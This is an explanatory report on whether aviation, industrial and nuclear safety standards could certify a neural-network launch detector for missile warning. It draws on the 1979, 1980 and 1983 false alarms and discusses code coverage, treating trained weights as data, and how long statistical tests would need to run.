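# Could safety standards from avionics and nuclear power certify AI for missile warning?

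## What would be certified, and what kinds of failure must be ruled out?

A missile warning system detects ballistic missile launches so that national leaders know within minutes whether an attack is under way. Its designers must guard against false alarms, where the system reports a launch that did not happen, and missed detections, where it fails to report a real one. Suppliers to the US Space Force say they now apply machine learning to the sensor data, which raises the question of how to show that such software is fit for the job.

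Other industries settle questions like this through certification, a formal decision by an authority that a system meets stated requirements and may go into use. The authority bases its decision on assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system does what it should and nothing dangerous. Four bodies of rules cover systems with stakes at all comparable to those of missile warning. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety functions in industry, such as the circuit that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure climbs too high. Nuclear power regulators have their own requirements for the software that stops a reactor. The US Department of Defense has rules for nuclear surety, its term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. All four were developed for code that one person writes and another can read. A learned detector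 is software that learns from example data how to tell missile launches from other sensor signals, and the part that makes the decision contains almost nothing a reviewer could read as code.

### The warning chain

The chain starts in orbit, where infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The Defense Support Program's satellites began doing this in 1970. The Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026, while it was still preparing to field its next generation of warning satellites (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The Space-Based Infrared System, which flew alongside the older satellites for years, is still operating.

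Missile warning also relies on ground radars. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), Space Operations Command's directive on the duties of the units involved, lists seven, at sites that include Cape Cod, California, Greenland, Alaska and North Dakota. A radar tracks the missile itself as a solid object, so whatever causes a false reading in an infrared sensor will not usually affect a radar in the same way. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's report on a run of false alarms, describes it as a fundamental feature of the system and is still one of the fullest public accounts of how the system works. The satellites would detect an attack first. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes,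 and the northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did, out of a flight of about half an hour. Until a radar detects the missile, the only evidence is infrared, and according to Space Operations Command, infrared data "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

Most processing of the infrared data happens at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the 2nd Space Warning Squadron runs the ground station. Its crews analyse, characterise and validate each event before they send it on. A joint operations centre then correlates satellite and ground data around the clock, according to *Missile Warning Center* by U.S. Space Forces - Space. That centre and the command centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, pass warnings and threat assessments to the US president and defense secretary, the Canadian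 prime minister and defence chief, and senior military commanders.

Most of what enters this chain is harmless. In 1980 the satellite system compared each infrared signature with those of previously observed Soviet missiles, and Hart and Goldwater noted that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. Duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They also held 78 and 69 conferences in those periods about detections that might have threatened North America, or nearly two a week. Four times they escalated to senior commanders, but they never convened the last kind of conference, which includes the president. The figures are old, but a sensor system sensitive enough to miss nothing will still show its crews things that are not attacks.

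### Public evidence of machine learning in the chain

The best evidence of fielded use concerns FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for processing infrared data. Its developer, SciTec (2025), announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted a second delivery on 23 September 2025. In a later press release, the company's president said that SciTec uses AI and machine learning to take in and process data from satellites in all orbits in real time. This is a contractor's claim, and it doesn't specify what the AI does. A learned component might clean up images, merge duplicate reports or pick out launches, and these tasks would need very different amounts of assurance. In Space Operations Command's official account of the same delivery, the strongest claim is "more automated".

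FORGE has also started with less critical work. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, says it is running at a centre for battlespace awareness and technical intelligence, with support for the 2nd Space Warning Squadron planned by early 2027.

Other items are plans or sales material. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked for bids on a tool to combine video, radar, satellite imagery and intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes the requirement for "confidence-scored alerts", which could go to an analyst or straight into an automated workflow. The tool must display results within five seconds of receiving data. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as a decision-support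 tool for overloaded operators. Space Systems Command also wants AI integrated with tracking satellites and interceptors, but that is part of missile defence, which involves shooting missiles down.

Missile warning crews already work alongside automation, which does not always outperform them. *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a profile from DVIDS, the US military's media service, credits a junior crew member with outperforming an automated task in missile event reporting every time, in both speed and accuracy. The profile was written to praise her, and it does not indicate that the automated task involved machine learning.

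The public evidence for some machine learning in infrared processing comes from the developer's own claims. It does not show that a learned model decides which tracks count as launches in the strategic warning mission. Classified systems could be further along.

### An example detector

No published design exists, so the detector described here is an invented example and corresponds to no real system.

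The detector's input is a track, which is a satellite's series of measurements of one hot spot: its brightness, its position, and how both change from one scan to the next. A neural network with about one million weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) turns the track into a score *s* between 0 and 1, where a high score means "launch". The developer trained the network on recorded tracks labelled as launches or as clutter, such as fires and reflections. A training program adjusted the weights until the scores matched the labels well. The developer then froze the model, so its weights no longer change. In service, the detector controls only the score that the crew sees beside the track and an alert that the display raises when *s* reaches a threshold *t*.

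Lowering the threshold *t* makes the detector miss fewer launches but raise more false alarms. Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms when there are many tracks. If the satellites produced 10,000 harmless tracks a day and the detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, the crew would see a false alert every ten days on average.

The example is deliberately an easy case for the standards. A million weights is very few for a modern network, and at four bytes each they take up about four megabytes. The model does not learn during operation or act on its own. If the existing rules cannot accommodate this detector, they are unlikely to accommodate anything bigger. Even at this size, an inspector could print out every weight but would find no line that corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore sunlight reflected from clouds".

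Certification would have to cover the network's weights, the code that prepares the tracks, the code and hardware that run the network, and the display, because the score could go wrong in any of them.

### Three false alarms

Engineers sort failures by cause because the remedy for one cause often does not fix another. Three well-known false alarms illustrate the kinds of failure that matter here, although the first two fit their categories less neatly than short accounts suggest.

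A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown that happens at an unpredictable time but at a measurable rate. Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more eighteen seconds later. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Hart and Goldwater traced the alarm to an integrated circuit in a device that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by sending a constant filler message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault, and it produced another false warning.

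According to a military record posted by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the circuit "simply wore out", which would make this a plain case of random hardware failure. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again in tests (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). A worn-out part also should not have been able to trigger an attack warning by itself. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found too few software checks on outgoing warning messages. If the filler message had looked different from an attack warning, the same broken circuit would have produced gibberish. NORAD changed the format afterwards.

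That weakness in the message design was a systematic failure, meaning a flaw in specification, design or use that recurs whenever the same conditions do. The alarm of 9 November 1979 is a purer example. Displays showed a mass Soviet attack, and ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not on board. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how it happened, but the underlying mistake is clear enough, since NORAD was running tests on the same computers it used for warning. It built a separate test facility for $16 million, which GAO expected to end false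 alarms of this type.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet missile warning system raised a false alarm even though nothing had broken and nobody had mixed up any data. Shortly after midnight, a satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command of the control centre, judged that nobody would start a war with five missiles and treated the alarm as false. The leading explanation, from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), is that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun lay almost exactly in line, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to suppress background sunlight, but around the equinox that angle made the problem worse. The paper describes this explanation as a guess. The explanation is also a little hard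 to reconcile with the account from Chatham House, a London policy institute, in which Petrov checked other satellites and their readings agreed with the first.

If the reconstruction is right, this was a performance insufficiency, meaning that the system gave a wrong output because its sensing or decision rule was not good enough, although nothing was broken. Radars also have such failures. In October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a spent rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile launch. GAO made a similar distinction in its review of these episodes. It judged the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but expected that mistaken launch reports from a radar could happen again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

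Strictly speaking, the Soviet alarm was a systematic failure too. It would recur under the same sun and clouds, and a better specification would have told the software to reject reflected sunlight. Keeping the categories apart is still useful in practice, because reviewers find ordinary design flaws by comparing software with its requirements. The Soviet software may have met its requirements perfectly, but its designers didn't know a relevant fact about the world.

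The example detector could fail in all three ways. A damaged memory cell could alter a weight. A developer could mislabel training data, or install a version of the track-preparation code that does not match the trained model. Or the system could work as built and still give an unfamiliar glint off a cloud a score of 0.97. This last case would probably be the hardest for a crew to catch. In June 1980 the command posts recognized the alarm as false within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. A glint does appear in the sensor data, can look like a plausible launch, and gives every command post the same score. According to Chatham House, the Soviet console in 1983 showed the highest grade of reliability for the false launches, which was partly why Petrov became suspicious.

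### The four bodies of rules

The four sets of rules mostly address the first two kinds of failure, but with different emphases. DO-178C concentrates on design flaws, since software does not wear out. IEC 61508 also sets numerical targets for breakdowns. Nuclear power regulators worry especially about common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent channels. The surety rules address accidental and unauthorised use of a weapon.

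| Rules | Who issues them | Who enforces them | What they grade | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | RTCA, a US standards body, jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE | Aviation authorities, when they approve an aircraft or its equipment | Software, from level A (most critical) to E | Requirements traced through to code, reviews, and tests that exercise the code's structure |
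| IEC 61508 | The International Electrotechnical Commission | No single authority; industry regulators, customers and independent assessors | Safety functions, from level 1 to 4 (most demanding) | A failure target for the function and set methods for developing its software |
| Nuclear power plant rules | National regulators, drawing on international and engineering standards | The same regulators, through licensing | Plant systems, by their importance to safety | Predictable behaviour, independent channels and protection against common-cause failure |
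| Nuclear surety rules | The US Department of Defense and the armed services | Certification and safety offices inside the military | Weapon system equipment and software, by their role in controlling a nuclear weapon | Design analysis and evaluation against accidental or unauthorised use |

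## What does DO-178C ask for, and where does a neural network fail to fit?

Before applying DO-178C, engineers assess the safety of the whole aircraft and work out the worst thing that could happen if the software went wrong. Their answer sets the software's design assurance level (DAL), from A to E. Flight control software gets level A if an error in it could crash the aircraft. A tool that suggests a better cruising altitude can get level D, because the pilot can ignore it. The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developer must meet. The counts in this table come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics software.

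| Level | Worst effect of a software error | Objectives | How tests must cover the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
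| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

An objective in DO-178C is a result that the developer must demonstrate, and the method is fairly open. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), which reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), notes that a developer may replace the activities DO-178C describes with others if the authority agrees, so an unusual technology is not automatically excluded. But it also found that DO-178C rarely explains why a given set of objectives is enough, so anyone proposing a substitute has to guess what the original objective was for.

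The scheme also depends heavily on good requirements. DO-178C treats software as safe if it correctly implements its requirements, and assumes that the earlier safety work put everything necessary into them. Holloway and Graydon note that a developer who follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements. The Soviet warning software of 1983 may be an example.

### One requirement, from specification to test

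Suppose a missile warning system used a hand-written rule instead of a neural network. Its high-level requirement might be: "Raise an alert when a track is bright and either it is accelerating or a second satellite has confirmed it." Low-level requirements would make each term precise enough to program. "Bright", for instance, might mean above a certain intensity on three successive scans. The programmer would then write something like this:

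```
if (bright and (accelerating or confirmed)) then raise_alert
```

Testers write tests from the requirements and run them on the finished program. Throughout, the developer keeps a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is called traceability, and it lets reviewers start from a requirement and confirm that code implements it, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it serves.

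Some of the checks require independence, meaning that the person who verifies an item must not be the person who produced it, according to Ansys' *What is DO-178C*. Holloway and Graydon show that level B adds this requirement to a dozen checks that level C already requires, such as whether the source code complies with its low-level requirements.

Software tools need scrutiny too if nobody checks their output. A developer who uses a program to generate code can either test the code as though a person had written it or qualify the generator, which means showing that the tool is trustworthy. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, used a qualified generator to produce the code for a neural network, which let them skip the code's low-level tests. The program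 that trains a network is also a tool that writes part of the product, but qualifying it would help much less, because even a flawless training program will produce bad weights from bad data.

### What coverage is supposed to catch

Passing tests means little if the tests are too few. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes a two-step check. Analysts first confirm that every requirement has adequate tests, then run them and measure which parts of the code they exercise (structural coverage). If some code never runs, either a requirement is missing or the program does something that nobody specified.

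Statement coverage, which starts at level C, means that every statement has run at least once. For the alert rule, one test that raises an alert is enough. Decision coverage, added at level B, means that each decision has come out both ways, which takes two tests. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), where tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The alert rule has three conditions, and four tests will do:

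| Test | Bright | Accelerating | Confirmed | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in brightness, tests 1 and 3 only in acceleration, and tests 3 and 4 only in confirmation. In each pair, the outcome changes. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four, and the difference grows quickly with the number of conditions.

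Now suppose a programmer left a shortcut in the rule, so that it also raises an alert whenever a variable called `test_mode` is on. The requirement does not mention this variable, so all four tests leave it off. Every statement still runs and the decision still evaluates to both true and false, so the program satisfies the coverage criteria for level B. It fails MC/DC, because no test shows `test_mode` changing the outcome. Somebody then has to justify the shortcut or delete it. A missile warning developer would want to find such a shortcut, because NORAD had a false alarm in November 1979 when simulated attack data reached the live displays.

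### Two weight files with the same coverage

In the example detector, a neural network replaces the rule. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In a simple network, the code that does this is barely longer than the alert rule:

```
for each layer
    for each neuron in the layer
        sum = bias
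        for each input to the neuron
            sum = sum + weight * input
        output = maximum(0, sum)
```

(The bias is one more trained number, and a final line of arithmetic converts the last sum into the score *s*.)

These few lines perform about a million multiplications to process a single track. Apart from when to stop looping, the only decision is whether a sum is greater than zero. With hundreds of neurons, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so one track exercises both outcomes. The decision has only one condition, so the same test can also satisfy MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in civil aviation.

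This problem is well known. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input covered 100% of a network's code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, likewise say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can be enough to cover all the code.

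Suppose the detector has two weight files, one holding the trained weights and the other a million random numbers. The same code reads either file, and the same test track exercises all of that code, so both versions reach 100% coverage. The code that compares *s* with the threshold *t* is ordinary software, and testers can cover it separately by feeding it scores directly.

The random file would not get into service, because it would fail the requirements-based tests for recognizing launches. A more worrying weight file would pass every test but also give high scores to sunlit clouds, which the tests did not include. In hand-written code, a special case that the tests missed would usually show up as lines or conditions that never took effect. The network has no separate lines for clouds, so its coverage report shows full coverage despite the missing test.

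Researchers have tried to fix this by measuring coverage inside the network. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) evaluates several measures, including a version of MC/DC in which tests must show that each neuron in one layer independently affects the neurons in the next. Scores on these measures can at least differ between sets of weights, but it isn't clear what a good score would prove. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects that conditions in ordinary code correspond to natural divisions of the input, such as "bright" and "not bright", but nobody can dictate what an individual neuron means.

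The same paper concludes that full MC/DC on a network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the function each neuron applies. A smooth function such as tanh has no branches, so there is nothing to cover. The maximum function gives each neuron an on and an off state, so a thousand neurons could in principle produce 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations.

### A million weights and one requirement

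Traceability fails for a related reason. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match individual weights to the functions they perform, because a training algorithm set them all together and people can't read the result. A developer could accurately link the entire weight file to the single requirement "distinguish launches from clutter", but that link would be nearly useless. A reviewer who found `test_mode` in the alert rule could ask what it was for and get an answer, but nobody could explain an individual weight that way.

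One workaround is to treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues borrow this idea from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, in which engineers build a working model of the function and derive code from it. The code can then be traced to the network because it performs the same arithmetic. But from level C upwards, the developer must also show that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level requirements, and human reviewers cannot check a million weights for consistency.

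### Could the weights count as data?

The best reply to these problems is to treat weights as data rather than code. DO-178C already has a category, called a parameter data item, for data that changes what a program does without changing its code, such as a configuration table. The developer keeps the data in a separate file with its own version control and must show that the file is correct and complete. If weights are parameter data, the inference code can go through DO-178C as ordinary software, and only the weight file needs special treatment.

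Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, separated the weights from the code in a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. They assumed that the network needed level C. Its inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, each sampled 25 times. Separating the weights lets the developer retrain the network without redoing the evidence for the code.

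The team checked the weight file in three main ways. A checksum calculated at startup confirms that the file has not changed. A limit on the overall size of the weights, combined with a mathematical analysis of the network, ensures that no calculation exceeds the range the computer can represent. The third check required the average error to be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and it was 1.9% on 2,110 test samples. By resampling those errors 10,000 times, the team estimated with 99% confidence that the average error across the intended operating conditions was below 2%.

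Most of these checks would not distinguish good weights from random ones. If the developer approved a file of random weights by mistake, its checksum would match. The size limit is the size of the weights before training began, so those untrained weights would pass if the developer shrank them all by 1%, and only the accuracy test would reject them.

So the weights have to meet a statistical requirement for the whole network. Valot and colleagues say they cannot specify the correct output for a particular input, only how large the errors may be on average.

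Dmitriev and colleagues rejected the parameter data route. They read DO-178C as requiring the developer to verify "all behavior" of the program that results from the data file. That is feasible for a small table, but they argue that it is not for a large network that nobody can read. The disagreement is about whether an authority would accept average accuracy as a substitute for checking all behaviour. The helicopter team calls its proposal a good starting point for certification.

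Substituting averages seems more reasonable for helicopter weight than for missile warning. The detector's requirement might allow one false alarm per 100,000 harmless tracks within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. Suppose one harmless track in a million is a glint off a cloud, and the detector reports every one of them as a launch. Those glints would use up only a tenth of the allowance, so the detector could easily pass. But with 10,000 harmless tracks a day, the crew would see a plausible-looking false launch from a glint about every hundred days. The developer could write and test a separate requirement for glints, but only after learning that glints were a problem.

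### Does DO-178C ban non-deterministic software?

The DO-178C objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out level by level do not include a ban on non-deterministic software, which can respond differently to the same input. People often say that the standard has such a ban and that it rules out neural networks. Repeatability still matters, because a test result is good evidence about a program only if the program will behave the same way next time. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe deterministic testing as one of the assumptions on which current standards rest.

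A frozen network can satisfy that assumption. The detector's score looks like a probability, but it is computed without randomness, so a track that scores 0.97 once will score 0.97 again. The helicopter network has an internal memory, and Valot and colleagues reset it before each estimate so that the output depends only on the current input. Getting identical results from different processors and compilers takes some care, but conventional software has the same engineering problem. The harder problem for DO-178C is that a network can be wrong in the same way every time without anyone being able to find the mistake by reading the network.

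### The gaps that the industry listed

The aviation industry described these problems itself in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known as AIR6988. For that report, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an engineering standards body, compared existing standards with the way developers build learned systems. The committee later summarized the mismatch on a slide for the FAA, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that engineers design from knowledge, that people design software for other people to understand and audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the design comes from data, people can't directly understand a complex model, and a machine produces the low-level design, which doesn't trace directly to the functional requirements.

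Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise further concerns from AIR6988. The most important for missile warning is probably whether the training data are sufficient. If the data leave out some situation, the network may behave in unintended ways that conventional verification is poor at finding. A review of the detector's training data might therefore reveal more than a review of its code. For example, it could show, before any testing, that the data contain no tracks from the weeks around the equinox.

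Combining learned components with conventional ones is another concern. Engineers describe a network's performance with probabilities, but the software around it generally expects definite values. A display that turns the network's score into an alert hides the score's uncertainty from the crew unless designers find a way to show it.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that AIR6988 found traditional development assurance insufficient on its own. Version control, requirements reviews and tests of the surrounding code still apply to the detector.

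### Why lower levels are easier

DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. At level D, the developer has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, which people can write in ordinary language and test with ordinary methods. Most of the trouble for a neural network starts at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements, source code and structural coverage first apply.

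Dmitriev and colleagues therefore conclude that a frozen network could meet every applicable objective at level D under the existing rules. Level D does include an objective to show that parameter data is correct and complete, but they avoid it by not classifying the weights as parameter data. This is odd, because the same million numbers would need a demanding check if they were stored in a separate file but not if they were built into the program. Level D is easier to meet because it requires less evidence, but the network is no better understood than at level A.

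Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed a method of compliance for Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude adviser, a small neural network at level D. At level C, developers have to start making exceptions. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an attempt to meet level C with a network that recognizes runway signs, left statement coverage out of its scope because the result would not be representative. ED-324/ARP6983, the draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025, also goes no higher than level C.

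Aviation's hazard scale does not include a false report of nuclear attack. If an authority classified the detector by its worst possible outcome, it would have to assign level A. An argument for a lower level would depend on the crew, who see the detector's score and decide how to respond.

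## What does a safety integrity level promise, and could testing prove it?

DO-178C sets how much evidence a developer must produce, but it sets no numerical limit on how often the software may fail. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, gives a numerical failure target for each safety integrity level. A numerical target looks promising for a learned detector, because its developer can measure an average error rate more easily than explain any single decision.

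The standard assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each individual safety function, such as "close the fuel valve when the pressure passes 40 bar". *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of teaching notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives two scales. One limits the probability that a function fails when needed, and applies to functions that have to act less than once a year on average. The other limits dangerous failures per hour, and applies to functions that act more often or run all the time.

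| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> |

If the pressure in a plant gets too high once a year, and the valve function fails once in 200 demands (SIL 2), the expected accident rate falls from one a year to one every 200 years. Lundteigen notes that some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, although railway signalling relies on it.

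### Where the numbers come from

Engineers calculate these probabilities from the failure rates of hardware. Suppose a valve jams once per million hours on average, and nobody notices until the next inspection. With yearly inspections, a jammed valve stays jammed for half a year on average, so the probability that it is jammed at a random moment is about 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0044. That falls in the SIL 2 band. Inspecting the same valve monthly would lower the probability to about 0.0004, which is SIL 3.

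The calculation works because valves break at a measurable rate and inspections find the broken ones. A software design flaw is present from the start rather than developing between inspections. In NORAD's false alarm of June 1980, the calculation would have covered the faulty circuit but not the decision to send filler messages in the same format as an attack warning.

IEC 61508 therefore deals with systematic failures by prescribing methods that depend on the SIL. Lundteigen summarizes one table, which covers programming languages. At every level, the standard highly recommends a language whose compiler can catch many mistakes, and advises against features that are hard to verify, such as recursion. At SIL 3 and 4, it adds automated checks for error-prone parts of the language.

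A SIL 3 claim for a function that includes software thus combines a calculated failure rate for the hardware with a judgement that SIL 3 methods leave few enough flaws in the software, but nobody measures whether they do. The standard's third edition, which is close to publication, distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the "systematic capability" its developers have achieved, according to IEC (2026).

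The example detector's developer could follow every prescribed method for the code that runs the network without showing that the weights work well. The same is true under DO-178C.

### The clause on artificial intelligence

The current edition dates from 2010 and mentions artificial intelligence in its tables of software methods. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, says the standard lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if the assessor accepts the reasons for it. Lundteigen reads the edition more strictly, writing that it "does not permit" AI.

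The entry may be about AI that helps a system recover from its own faults, rather than AI that detects launches. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reprint of the first edition's guide to techniques, indexes the technique as "Artificial intelligence fault correction". The developer of a network that decides whether a track is a launch could therefore argue that the entry does not apply.

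Winning that argument would not help much, because the 2010 edition expects safety software to have four properties that, according to Lundteigen, AI has difficulty providing: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The example detector is at least repeatable, because its weights are frozen, but its specification is only implicit in the training data.

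The objections might not be permanent. When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, Lundteigen recalls, engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Relays were easy to understand, whereas software was opaque and hard to verify, and its faults could stay hidden for years. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those doubts. But it relied heavily on making programs simple enough to read, which is not possible with a million trained weights.

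The third edition of IEC 61508 addresses AI directly. IEC lists voting on the final draft as closing on 13 November 2026. In its blog post *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the consultancy Gofore expects the main parts to become official in 2027. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body's page for the 2025 draft, describes three classes of AI. The draft covers class I, which existing safety methods can handle, and class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate specification still in preparation. Class III, for which no adequate methods exist yet, falls outside that provision.

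A note in the same draft allows hardware to have a SIL regardless of the class of AI it runs. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor for neural networks, but the rating would not cover whether a network running on it can recognize a missile.

### Two targets for one detector

The example detector can fail in two ways, which IEC 61508 would measure on different scales. Attacks are very rare, so a missed launch is a failure on demand, measured as a probability per demand. The detector must also correctly dismiss thousands of harmless tracks every day, so a false alarm is a failure in continuous operation, measured as a rate per hour.

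Industrial safety functions rarely have this double problem. If a pressure circuit shuts down a plant for no reason, the owner loses money but the plant ends up in a safe state, so the standard classes the failure as safe. Missile warning has no safe state, because missing an attack and raising a false alert are both dangerous. Moving the detector's threshold *t* makes one of these failures less likely but the other more likely.

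The false alarm target is very demanding. At one error per 100,000 harmless tracks, the example detector would raise a false alert every ten days, or about 0.004 per hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. To meet it, the detector would need an error rate about 400 times lower, or one error per 42 million harmless tracks. SIL 4 would require fewer than one error per 42 billion.

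An assessor might set an easier target because the crew can reject a false alert before it leads to disaster. That would shift part of the required risk reduction onto the crew, and someone would then have to show how reliably they reject plausible false alerts.

### How long would a test have to run?

If inspection cannot show that the weights are good enough, the developer could try to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose the detector fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, the developer needs a test long enough that a detector failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing it:

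(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. For continuous operation, the same reasoning gives a failure-free test time of 3 divided by the hourly failure rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
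|---|---|---|
| Within the limit for SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Within the limit for SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| Within the limit for SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Within the limit for SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

These are minimum figures, because they only show that the failure rate is below the upper end of each band. The guide reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards applies the same formula to the lower end, which gives 30,000 tests at SIL 3. The figures also assume that the detector never fails during the test. If it fails once, the developer needs about 4.7/*p* trials in total to make the same claim. Retraining the detector to fix the failure changes its weights, so strictly speaking the developer has to start the test again.

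The numbers of demands look manageable, since a computer can run 30,000 tracks through the example detector in very little time. Getting enough hours of data is harder. The developer can replay recorded data much faster than real time, but only has as many hours as the satellites have recorded. Even if the military had kept every track since 1970, when the first warning satellites went into service, and the detector replayed all 56 years without a false alarm, the record would amount to about 490,000 hours, which is enough for SIL 1 but well short of SIL 2. The developer would also have to leave out any years used for training, and results on data from a 1970s sensor may be weak evidence of how the detector will handle data from a modern one.

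### What counts as a trial?

According to the same guide, the rule works only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in real operation, the runs are independent, and the testers notice every failure.

A satellite that scans its field of view every ten seconds would deliver 30,000 scans in three and a half days, but these would amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because successive scans show nearly the same clouds under nearly the same sun. If the detector handles one scan correctly, it will probably handle the next, so the second scan adds almost no information. A week of flawless scans in June would not reveal a problem with sunlight reflected from high clouds around the equinox.

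Counting whole tracks instead of scans only partly solves this. Survey statisticians correct for clustered samples by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *r* is the correlation between its members. Three days of harmless tracks give three clusters of 10,000. If errors on the same day have a correlation of only 0.01, those 30,000 tracks are worth about 300 independent ones, though the correction is rough for very rare errors.

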